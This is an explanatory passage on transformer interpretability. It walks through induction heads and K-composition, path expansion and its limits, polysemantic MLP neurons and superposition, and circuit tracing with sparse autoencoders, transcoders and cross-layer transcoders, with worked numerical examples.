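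The path expansion of the attention score contains a term for this match:

Id ⊗ Aᵍ ⊗ (W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_OVᵍ W_E)

On the query side, the current token enters directly, which gives Id. On the key side, the token before the source passes through the previous-token head g. The matrix in brackets contains a score for every possible pair of these tokens, and an induction head needs high scores where the two tokens match.

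A one-layer model cannot do this because its key for "fox" depends only on "fox" and its position, not on "red". A copying head in such a model can make "fox" more likely after "red" if the two often appear together in general, but it cannot use the fact that they appeared together earlier in this text. An induction head can use that fact, and it relies less on the phrase having appeared in the training text.

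When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in these models attend to the start marker and do nothing. Models that put position information into the stream can form induction heads another way, with heads passing along token positions that are used to find where to attend.

The attention patterns alone would show that the previous-token head attends one token back, but not that a later head depends on it to find matches. Gradients can miss this dependence too. If the matching score rises from 5 to 6, the attention on "fox" rises only from about 97 to 99 percent. A gradient-based attribution would therefore assign little importance to the first "red", even though the later head could not have found "fox" without it.

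### Checking the explanation, and a bug

Ordinary text is a weak test of the induction account, because a head might attend to "fox" for some other reason. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew a sequence of tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated it three times, so that knowing which tokens usually go together would not help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

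The researchers then checked the mechanism in the weights with the eigenvalue test they had used to identify copying heads in one-layer models. In the K-composition term, positive eigenvalues indicate that the head matches identical tokens. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this term and their OV circuits.

They acknowledged a possible circularity, since they had chosen these heads for their high K-composition. But a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues, which would make the head avoid matches, and K-composition did not require the OV circuits to copy.

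After publication they found a bug in the software that had produced the composition diagram. To save time, the software reordered factors in long matrix products. This is safe for the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, but it generally changes the Frobenius norm. For example, take

```
A = 0 1     B = 1 0
    0 0         0 0
```

AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0, while BA is equal to A and has norm 1. Both products have trace 0.

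For K-composition, the software should have computed the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, but it could compute the norm of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O instead. Here W_Q and W_K belong to the later head, and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The second norm is large when the later head builds its queries from the same part of the stream that the earlier head copied. Induction heads do this, so the faulty measure made them stand out and filtered out other composition.

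The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall than the first version did. Mainly, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simple two-head circuit is only part of how they find matches. The bug ties the selection of heads more closely to the property that the eigenvalue test measures, which makes circularity a somewhat more serious worry. But the bug cannot explain the signs of the eigenvalues, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm.

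### Measuring the contribution of paths by length

The composition scores suggested that two-head paths matter little in this model, but 144 small contributions could add up. Removing them directly is awkward because the model never computes them separately. Elhage and colleagues devised a way to limit the length of the paths by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
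2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only the embedding, and the loss shows how well the direct path predicts without help.
3. Run it with the same patterns again. Add the outputs saved in the previous run, and save the new ones. The logits now contain the direct path and all the single-head paths.
4. Repeat the third step. Each further run allows paths to pass through one more head.

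The drop in loss between successive runs measures how much the newly included paths contribute. In the two-layer model, two-head paths reduced the loss only slightly, consistent with the low V-composition scores. After dividing the single-head paths by layer, the researchers concluded that the second-layer heads deserved the most attention.

An induction head counts as a single-head path in this test, because its saved pattern already includes the effect of the previous-token head. The result is therefore evidence only about V-composition. The test also adds paths from shortest to longest, so if long and short paths supply the same prediction, it counts toward the short ones. The researchers expected virtual heads to be more useful in larger models, where there are many more of them and where some tasks, such as tracking the tense of a passage, need to move only a little information.

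### Attention heads in place of relative positions

Path expansion also connects transformers to InceptionV1, whose convolutions have separate weights for each offset. On a sequence of single numbers, for instance, a convolution might compute

yᵢ = 2xᵢ + 3xᵢ₋₁

For the input (1, 4, 2), the current positions contribute (2, 8, 4) and the previous positions contribute (0, 3, 12), so the output is (2, 11, 16). Two attention heads could do the same if one always attended to the current token and the other to the previous one, with weights of 2 and 3. When every position has many channels, each weight becomes a matrix. Elhage and colleagues write the general rule as

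W ∗ x = Σ Aᵛ ⊗ Wᵛ

where v runs over the offsets and Aᵛ is a pattern that always attends to offset v. A 5×5 convolution in InceptionV1 is therefore a sum of 25 fixed attention patterns, each with its own matrix of weights between channels.

Path expansion of a transformer produces sums of the same form, with one weight matrix for the residual stream and one for each head. In a model with one attention layer followed by an MLP layer, the effect of the tokens on the neurons, before the activation function, is

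Id ⊗ W_I W_E + Σ Aʰ ⊗ (W_I W_OVʰ W_E)

With 12 heads, 13 numbers link a given token to a given neuron, one for each head and one for the direct path. A researcher can read them somewhat like the 25 cells of a grid in InceptionV1. If a neuron has a weight of 3 for "New" through a previous-token head and 0 through the direct path, it fires more when the previous token was "New", but "New" as the current token does not affect it.

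The analogy between attention heads and convolution offsets is exact only for heads that attend to fixed offsets. A head that attends to the previous verb may attend two tokens back in one sentence and ten in another. A researcher has to find out where that head attends before interpreting a weight labeled with it, and in a deep model this depends on Q- and K-composition. The heads also have no spatial order, so their weights do not form a picture. A head's low rank limits how much information it can carry, a limit that does not apply to the weights for one offset of a convolution.

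### Where path expansion runs into trouble

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths even with frozen attention patterns and no MLP layers. For GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads, the number has 191 digits. Short paths are still manageable, since only 9,649 paths in the 12-layer model pass through two heads or fewer. But nearly all the others are much longer, and their total effect isn't guaranteed to be small. The ablation by length can measure that effect without listing the paths, but it doesn't show which of the long ones matter.

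Layer normalization makes paths through different layers hard to compare. If the stream's standard deviation is 2 before the first layer and 10 before the second, normalization scales the same vector down five times as much before the second layer, whatever the weights are. On a given text, the division only multiplies each path by a number, so the expansion remains valid, but the raw weights no longer rank the paths correctly. Elhage and colleagues suggest training models with batch normalization, whose scaling stays fixed after training, so it can be merged into the weights.

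MLP layers are a more serious obstacle. Suppose two paths contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a neuron with a ReLU. The neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but applying the ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Because the output can't be split into a sum of separate contributions this way, the expansion has to stop at the neuron's input and start again at its output. The 2021 models had no MLP layers, so this problem did not arise, but those layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

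### Induction and K-composition in a production model

Induction heads also occur in larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found them in all layers of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copy literally, as in the fox example. Those in the middle layers match more loosely, for example by pairing words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists.

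One such head matches rhymes. At the end of a line finishing with "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" and predicts another line break. To see why, the researchers split its attention score among pairs of features from a learned dictionary. The most important pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in literal induction. Because this head matches sounds rather than tokens, the token-by-token QK term that explained the 2021 heads would not have revealed the matching.

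Luger and colleagues also traced a case of K-composition in which a head attended to a seemingly irrelevant token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a". An earlier head had attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features related to Zambia into the residual stream at that position. The later head read those features through its keys. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that the later head favors pairs that don't belong together, though the researchers say they understand only part of what it does.

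### Composition scores against a known circuit

A circuit in GPT-2 small is a wider test of whether weights can reveal composition. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Alice". In 2023, Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify 26 heads involved in this task. This method replaces what one component passes to another with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

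Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few strong directions. If two heads use the same 64 dimensions of the stream, their composition score is only 1/√64 = 0.125 when all the dimensions have equal strength, but approaches 1 when a single shared direction dominates both heads. Standard ways of simplifying a model's weights also change the score substantially.

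Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures only how much the two sets of dimensions overlap:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The θs are the angles between the dimensions one head writes to and those the other reads from, paired so that the best-aligned directions come first. The measure is 64 for full overlap and 0 for none, and it averages about 5.3 for random heads in GPT-2 small. In a two-layer attention-only model, it showed a clear link between the top induction head and both leading previous-token heads. The composition score was noisier and showed a clear link to only one of them.

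In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by projection kernel and by composition score, then checked how early the heads with known roles appeared in each ranking. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since 36 of the 144 heads had known roles, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The composition score was therefore of little use for finding this circuit, although it works on the two-layer models it was designed for. The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, but its averages there were below 0.3.

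The remaining high scores aren't necessarily wrong, since a head with no known role in this task may have a role in another. But the projection kernel also misses some connections. Only one of its 20 strongest V-composition links in GPT-2 small joined two heads with known roles, even though Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit uses V-composition. A measure based only on weights covers everything two heads could exchange, and this task may use only a small part of it.

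*Talking Heads (2024)* gives some reason to look at smaller parts of a head. In two language models, it found that components communicate through low-rank subspaces of the stream. In GPT-2, a three-dimensional subspace tracks the positions of items in a list, and the model makes more mistakes when the subspace has to represent many items. *Sparse Attention Decomposition (2024)* describes a graph of communication between GPT-2's heads on the name task, and reports that the graph's links generally have a causal effect on the model's ability to do the task.

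### Following paths on a particular text

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace paths through complete transformers, including their MLP layers. They freeze the attention patterns and MLP neuron activations at their values on one text. They divide credit for the target logit among the components that contributed to it, then divide each component's share among the earlier components that supplied its inputs, and so on back to the tokens. At each step through an attention head, they record whether the credit passed through its queries, keys or values.

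They compared the results with the name circuit on 100 prompts. The heads that suppress the repeated name always appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the inputs to the name movers' keys only 48 percent of the time, with a median rank of 10. The method also recovered the V-composition from heads that detect the repetition, and the K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads. Path patching had found the same three connections through interventions, and this agreement is good evidence that path analysis can identify the type of composition as well as the heads.

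A component can receive high credit without mattering for the task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on almost every prompt, including control prompts in which no name was repeated. On those controls, the heads from the known circuit mostly dropped out of the leading inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a constant bias. Discovering this required matched control prompts, which are not available for every task.

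In a separate experiment, researchers tested connection scores in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores measure how strongly a component's output affects the attention scores or neuron inputs of later layers on ordinary text. The researchers then removed that output from the later layers' inputs and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Within each layer, the rank correlation between scores and damage averaged between 0.72 and 0.96, depending on the model and the type of connection. These results extend well beyond GPT-2 small, but they concern the total influence of components rather than individual paths.

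These models still have too many paths to follow them all, so the researchers drop any path whose credit falls below a threshold and may miss many weak paths that matter together. They also divide credit at each head equally between queries, keys and values, a convention that the weights don't determine. Freezing the neurons lets a path continue through an MLP layer on that text, but it takes each neuron's activation as given. If a path runs from the second "Bob" through the first MLP layer to the values of a later head, for example, a researcher still has to know what the layer's neurons represent to say what the layer contributed.

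## Why MLP neurons were hard to use as readable units

Unlike the residual stream, the activations of an MLP layer have fixed axes. Each neuron applies an activation function to its own input, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron detects, and the procedure that explained InceptionV1's curve detectors ought to work. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described how it would work in a transformer, but they left MLP layers out of the models they studied because they had made much less progress with them than with attention heads.

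### Reading a neuron's inputs and outputs as tokens

For a neuron after one attention layer, path expansion gives a direct weight for each possible current token. It also gives, through each head, a weight for each token the head might attend to. These weights are much like the cells of a convolutional neuron's grid.

Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives one number per token, the amount by which a unit of activation directly changes that token's logit. A neuron in the last MLP layer of any model has only this direct effect.

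An invented neuron shows what the two halves can do together. It has a weight of 3 for "keep" through a head that attends fully to that word, a direct weight of 2 for "in", a bias of −4 and a ReLU:

| Text | From "keep" | From the current token | Input with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| keep … at | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| in, without "keep" | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

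If the neuron's output weights raise "mind" by 2 per unit of activation, the model promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and nowhere else in the table. A single attention head couldn't do this, so the one-layer models also promoted "keep … at mind".

### Why the neurons were hard to name

The ReLU makes this neuron useful, but it also stops the expansion at its input, so multiplying matrices is not enough to trace the neuron's effect on a later layer back to tokens. GeLU, the smooth variant of ReLU that Elhage and colleagues considered, stops the expansion in the same way.

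Researchers studying InceptionV1 worked around its ReLUs by reading one layer of named neurons at a time. The same approach would work for transformer MLPs if researchers could name the neurons in them.

Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons, except about 5 percent of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had seen reasons for optimism, since an MLP layer has a privileged basis. It is also four times as wide as the residual stream, and information can bypass it, so there should be less pressure to pack several features into one neuron.

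By 2023, work by Black and colleagues had provided significant evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* likewise starts from the problem that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. Spreading features over many neurons also makes the activation functions harder to handle. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, point out that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Circuits built from such features either become intractably large or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general.

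Skipping the MLP layers would leave most of the model unexplained. In a stream with d coordinates, an attention layer's four matrices usually contain 4d² weights in total, while an MLP layer's two matrices contain 8d², or two thirds of the combined weights. Elhage and colleagues add that many attention heads interact with MLP layers, so the attention weights aren't fully readable without them either.

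### Three features in two dimensions

The explanation they favored for polysemantic neurons was superposition, or storing more features than there are dimensions. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store some features, the model adds up their directions. To read one back, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so the weights from stored features to readings are

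```
             feature 1   feature 2   feature 3
reading 1       1.0        -0.5        -0.5
reading 2      -0.5         1.0        -0.5
reading 3      -0.5        -0.5         1.0
```

Applying a ReLU to the readings removes some of the errors:

| Active features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

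When only one feature is active, the result is exact. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are active, the stored vector is zero, so none of them can be recovered. How often these errors occur depends on how often the features appear together. If each is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the inputs with any feature at all contain more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57 percent. Superposition therefore works well for rare features, and a language model has many of those, such as the names of particular towns.

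The entries of −0.5 serve no purpose. They arise because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, and a third dimension would allow the model to set them all to zero. Someone reading the weights could mistake them for inhibition, as if the model had learned that feature 1 is evidence against feature 2. In a transformer, such entries would appear as virtual weights between a component that writes one feature and a component that reads another. They are the simplest case of interference weights, which also occur between learned features.

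### A missing basis and superposition are different problems

Superposition and the lack of a privileged basis both leave coordinates without a clear meaning, but a rotation can give each feature its own coordinate only if there is no superposition. For example, if a plane contains only two features, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate mixes both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them, so they are not in superposition. If the plane instead contains three features whose pairwise dot products are −0.5, rotation doesn't help, because the dot products stay the same in every basis and the three features still have to share two coordinates.

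An MLP layer can suffer from superposition even though it has a privileged basis. There are strong reasons to expect superposition in the residual stream too, which has no privileged basis. In a 50-layer example from Elhage and colleagues, the neurons on each side of layer 25 outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and the earlier neurons can pass information to the later ones only through the stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the stream a bottleneck activation and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret.

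Many neurons are silent on any given token, and several may write nearly the same thing, so the number of neurons does not measure how many features the stream holds. Still, a good choice of axes would be enough to make the stream readable only if there were far fewer features than neurons.

One way to attack superposition in MLP layers is to change the activation function. Anthropic researchers tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

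SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

In a layer of four neurons, the activation function turns a feature that arrives as (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), the input has the same length of 4, but the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 1. The function therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron. In a 2023 note on follow-up research, Elhage and colleagues mention having described a number of seemingly interpretable neurons in a model designed to have less superposition. However, this approach requires training a new model, so it does not help with existing ones.

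### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Most researchers responded by replacing neurons with learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organization Transluce and at Stanford argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as units for finding circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

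The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to score how much each unit contributed to the preference. They kept the highest-scoring units and replaced all the others with their average activations. On 40 held-out pairs, they then measured

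faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model has a difference of 5, the circuit 4.6 and nothing 1, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

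Much of the earlier pessimism about MLP neurons arose because previous comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. The layer's output weights have already converted the neuron activations into a vector on the residual stream's axes, so those coordinates don't correspond to individual neurons. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the output.

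Sparse autoencoder features still had a slight advantage until the researchers also changed the scoring method. They replaced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention patterns, the normalization and part of each activation function as constants, and multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by its gradient. Because neurons in Llama multiply two inputs together, RelP halves the credit at each product. For 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient would credit each with 6, or 12 in total. Halving gives each factor 3, so the credits add up to 6.

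With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

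These interventions are good evidence that single neurons can have an understandable causal role, but the sparsity results are weaker evidence that neurons are readable. On a narrow set of sentences, a polysemantic neuron may show only one of its meanings, so it can still belong to a small circuit. For example, one neuron from the agreement task activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Among the top 1,000 neurons, keeping about 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also removed 12 neurons from their case studies by hand because these were active on every dataset.

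*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that matching a sparse autoencoder is a more modest standard for a unit of analysis than it once seemed. The paper compares trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns stay random or nearly so. The trained ones scored 0.90 for interpretability and the random baselines 0.87. The comparison doesn't cover circuit size.

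### Strong activations and weak ones

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ask more directly what transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, which would split the "it" neuron into its English and Russian halves. They also keep only the 50 or so strongest activations at each token.

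How readable a neuron is depends on how strongly it fires. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an automated test measured how well one unit's examples can be told apart from another's. On the strongest examples, neurons did about as well as transcoder features, but on examples from the whole range of activations, they scored noticeably lower than the features. A researcher who looks only at a neuron's top examples can therefore give it a name that fits those examples but not its weaker activations. Sampling across the full range addressed this risk for the curve detectors.

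Neurons also miss very specific features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that activated that unit most. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases when the units were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons. Superposition predicts this, since each phrase is rare and there are far more phrases than neurons. A mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them at a time, reached 20.1 percent.

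In other respects the neurons performed well. Keeping only the strongest neurons in MLP layers badly damaged the model's predictions, but after the researchers trained one linear correction to the output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The neurons were still worse than transcoders at reproducing the layer's output, so some of what transcoders reproduce seems to matter little for the predictions.

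Many transcoder features were close copies of neurons, with similar input and output directions. Across 13 transcoders, these copies made up a substantial share of the features active in late layers, often more than half, but were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. At most of the sizes they tried, most features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron copies. This casts doubt on whether the remaining features all correspond to something in the model, though the researchers used only automated measures of interpretability and say little about weak activations.

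In one study of the color red, three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 fired when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". No neuron in that layer was dedicated to the color. The transcoder features there each combined two to four neurons, and some of these features responded only to red.

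## Tracing attribution through learned feature dictionaries

If neither stream coordinates nor single neurons make good units, researchers can try to learn better ones from the model's activations. They train a second network to express each token's activation vector as a combination of a few feature directions from a long list, called a dictionary. They can then trace a prediction back from feature to feature, as the Circuits researchers traced curve detectors back through named neurons.

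### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

The vectors v are the learned feature directions, the numbers f are the features' strengths on this token, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The encoder computes the strengths from x with a matrix and an activation function whose output is never negative, and the decoder stores the directions. There are usually many more features than coordinates in x.

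To train the autoencoder, researchers run the original model on a large amount of text, collect its activation vectors, and adjust the encoder and decoder to minimize

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes activity. The second term is necessary because a large dictionary can describe the same vector in many ways. For example, if three features in a plane are 120 degrees apart, their directions add up to zero, so the vector (2, 0) can be written as 2 times the first direction or as 3 times the first plus 1 times each of the others. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first.

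No term in this objective depends on human concepts or on how the model later uses x. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will turn out to be meaningful, but they have to check this afterwards.

### Circuits made of autoencoder features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had coordinates, but reconstruction errors still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. They kept each error as a node in the circuit, so that the features and errors together reproduced the model exactly.

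They looked for nodes that affect whether the model continues "The teacher" with "is" or "are". The direct test is to replace a node's value with its value on "The teachers" and measure the change in the model's preference. Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect as

effect ≈ gradient × (new value − old value)

This estimate was too low for some nodes in early layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps instead.

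Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance across four types of sentence, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favors the features because Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate as a neuron, even one with no activation function, a practice Arora and colleagues later criticized. The small circuits also depend on the error nodes, since removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

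The names of the features were useful in a separate experiment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Removing these raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4 to 54 percent, close to chance. The researchers could not repeat the experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

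Autoencoders are less suited to showing how an MLP layer turns one feature into another. They describe the vectors before and after the layer, but the connection between two features still runs through the layer's original neurons. The activation functions of those neurons make the strength of the connection vary from text to text.

*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* uses surnames to illustrate the problem. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP layer, but not whether English surnames also activate that later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

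### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

A transcoder has the same layout as an autoencoder but a different target. It receives the MLP layer's input and has to predict the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Each transcoder feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation zᵢ. A transcoder is a much wider MLP layer with few neurons active at a time. Researchers substitute it for the original layer and trace effects through its features instead of the original neurons.

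The substitution removes the neurons between one feature and the next. There is still a ReLU, but it acts on a feature only after all the contributions to that feature's input have been added up. For two features at the same token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to the input of a later feature j is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight of the kind that path expansion produces.

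A feature can also influence a later token through an attention head. With the attention pattern frozen, this contribution is

zᵢ · A · (eⱼᵀ W_OV dᵢ)

where A is the attention that the later token gives to the earlier one. If the feature has activation 3.0, the attention is 0.5 and the product of the encoder, OV matrix and decoder is 0.8, the contribution is 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If a second head contributes 3.0 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.3, the two together contribute 0.9. On another text, the activation might be 1.0 and the first head's attention 0.1, in which case that head contributes only 0.08, although the 0.8 has not changed. Layer normalization multiplies each contribution by a further factor, which also has to stay fixed for the effects to remain linear.

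Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At a given level of sparsity, the transcoders damaged the models' predictions no more than autoencoders did, although the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders only. They examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

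The researchers then used circuits to work out what a feature detects without reading any text that activates it, which guards against seeing only what one expects. They traced the inputs of one feature in a late layer of GPT-2 small to semicolon features at the current token, a feature for years just before it, one for surnames before that, and one for an opening parenthesis earlier still. They identified these input features by multiplying each one's encoder vector by the token embeddings, which shows the tokens that activate it most directly. They guessed that the late feature detects semicolons in citations. The text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

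In a second case, GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a year after 37. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of this ability, and with fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, because that feature promoted all two-digit years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not restore the original model's full performance.

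### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, one idea can appear as a long chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path passed through seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. To shorten such chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

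aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + W_dec^(2→l) a² + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷˡ is the reconstruction of the MLP output yˡ. JumpReLU outputs zero for inputs up to a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Suppose a layer-1 feature has activation 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 0.5) for layer 2. It adds (2, 0) to ŷ¹ and (0, 1) to ŷ².

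Training minimizes the errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ over layers ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ over features tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

where W_dec,i joins all of feature i's decoder vectors and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger. Simply adding up the activations, as in the earlier losses, would keep pushing strong features down.

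Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the research model, the largest CLT had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

The researchers also replaced all the MLP layers of the research model with the largest CLT and let errors build up from layer to layer. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was at least 80 percent confident. This is a demanding test, but a model whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so they corrected the errors before tracing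 anything.

### From one prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features on a prompt lead to a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in seven steps:

1. Train the transcoder on activations from a wide range of text.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and save its attention patterns, normalization factors and MLP outputs.
3. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the real output and the reconstruction. With these error terms, every logit matches the original model's on this prompt.
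4. Keep the attention patterns, normalization factors and error terms fixed, and compute the edges. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight that sums over every route through the stream and the attention heads.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Name the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

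After the fourth step, the edges into a feature add up to its input, so the graph completely accounts for the feature's activation. But some of the edges come from error terms, which have no incoming edges, so attribution can't be traced back past them.

For pruning, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. They collect these shares in a matrix A and compute

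B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

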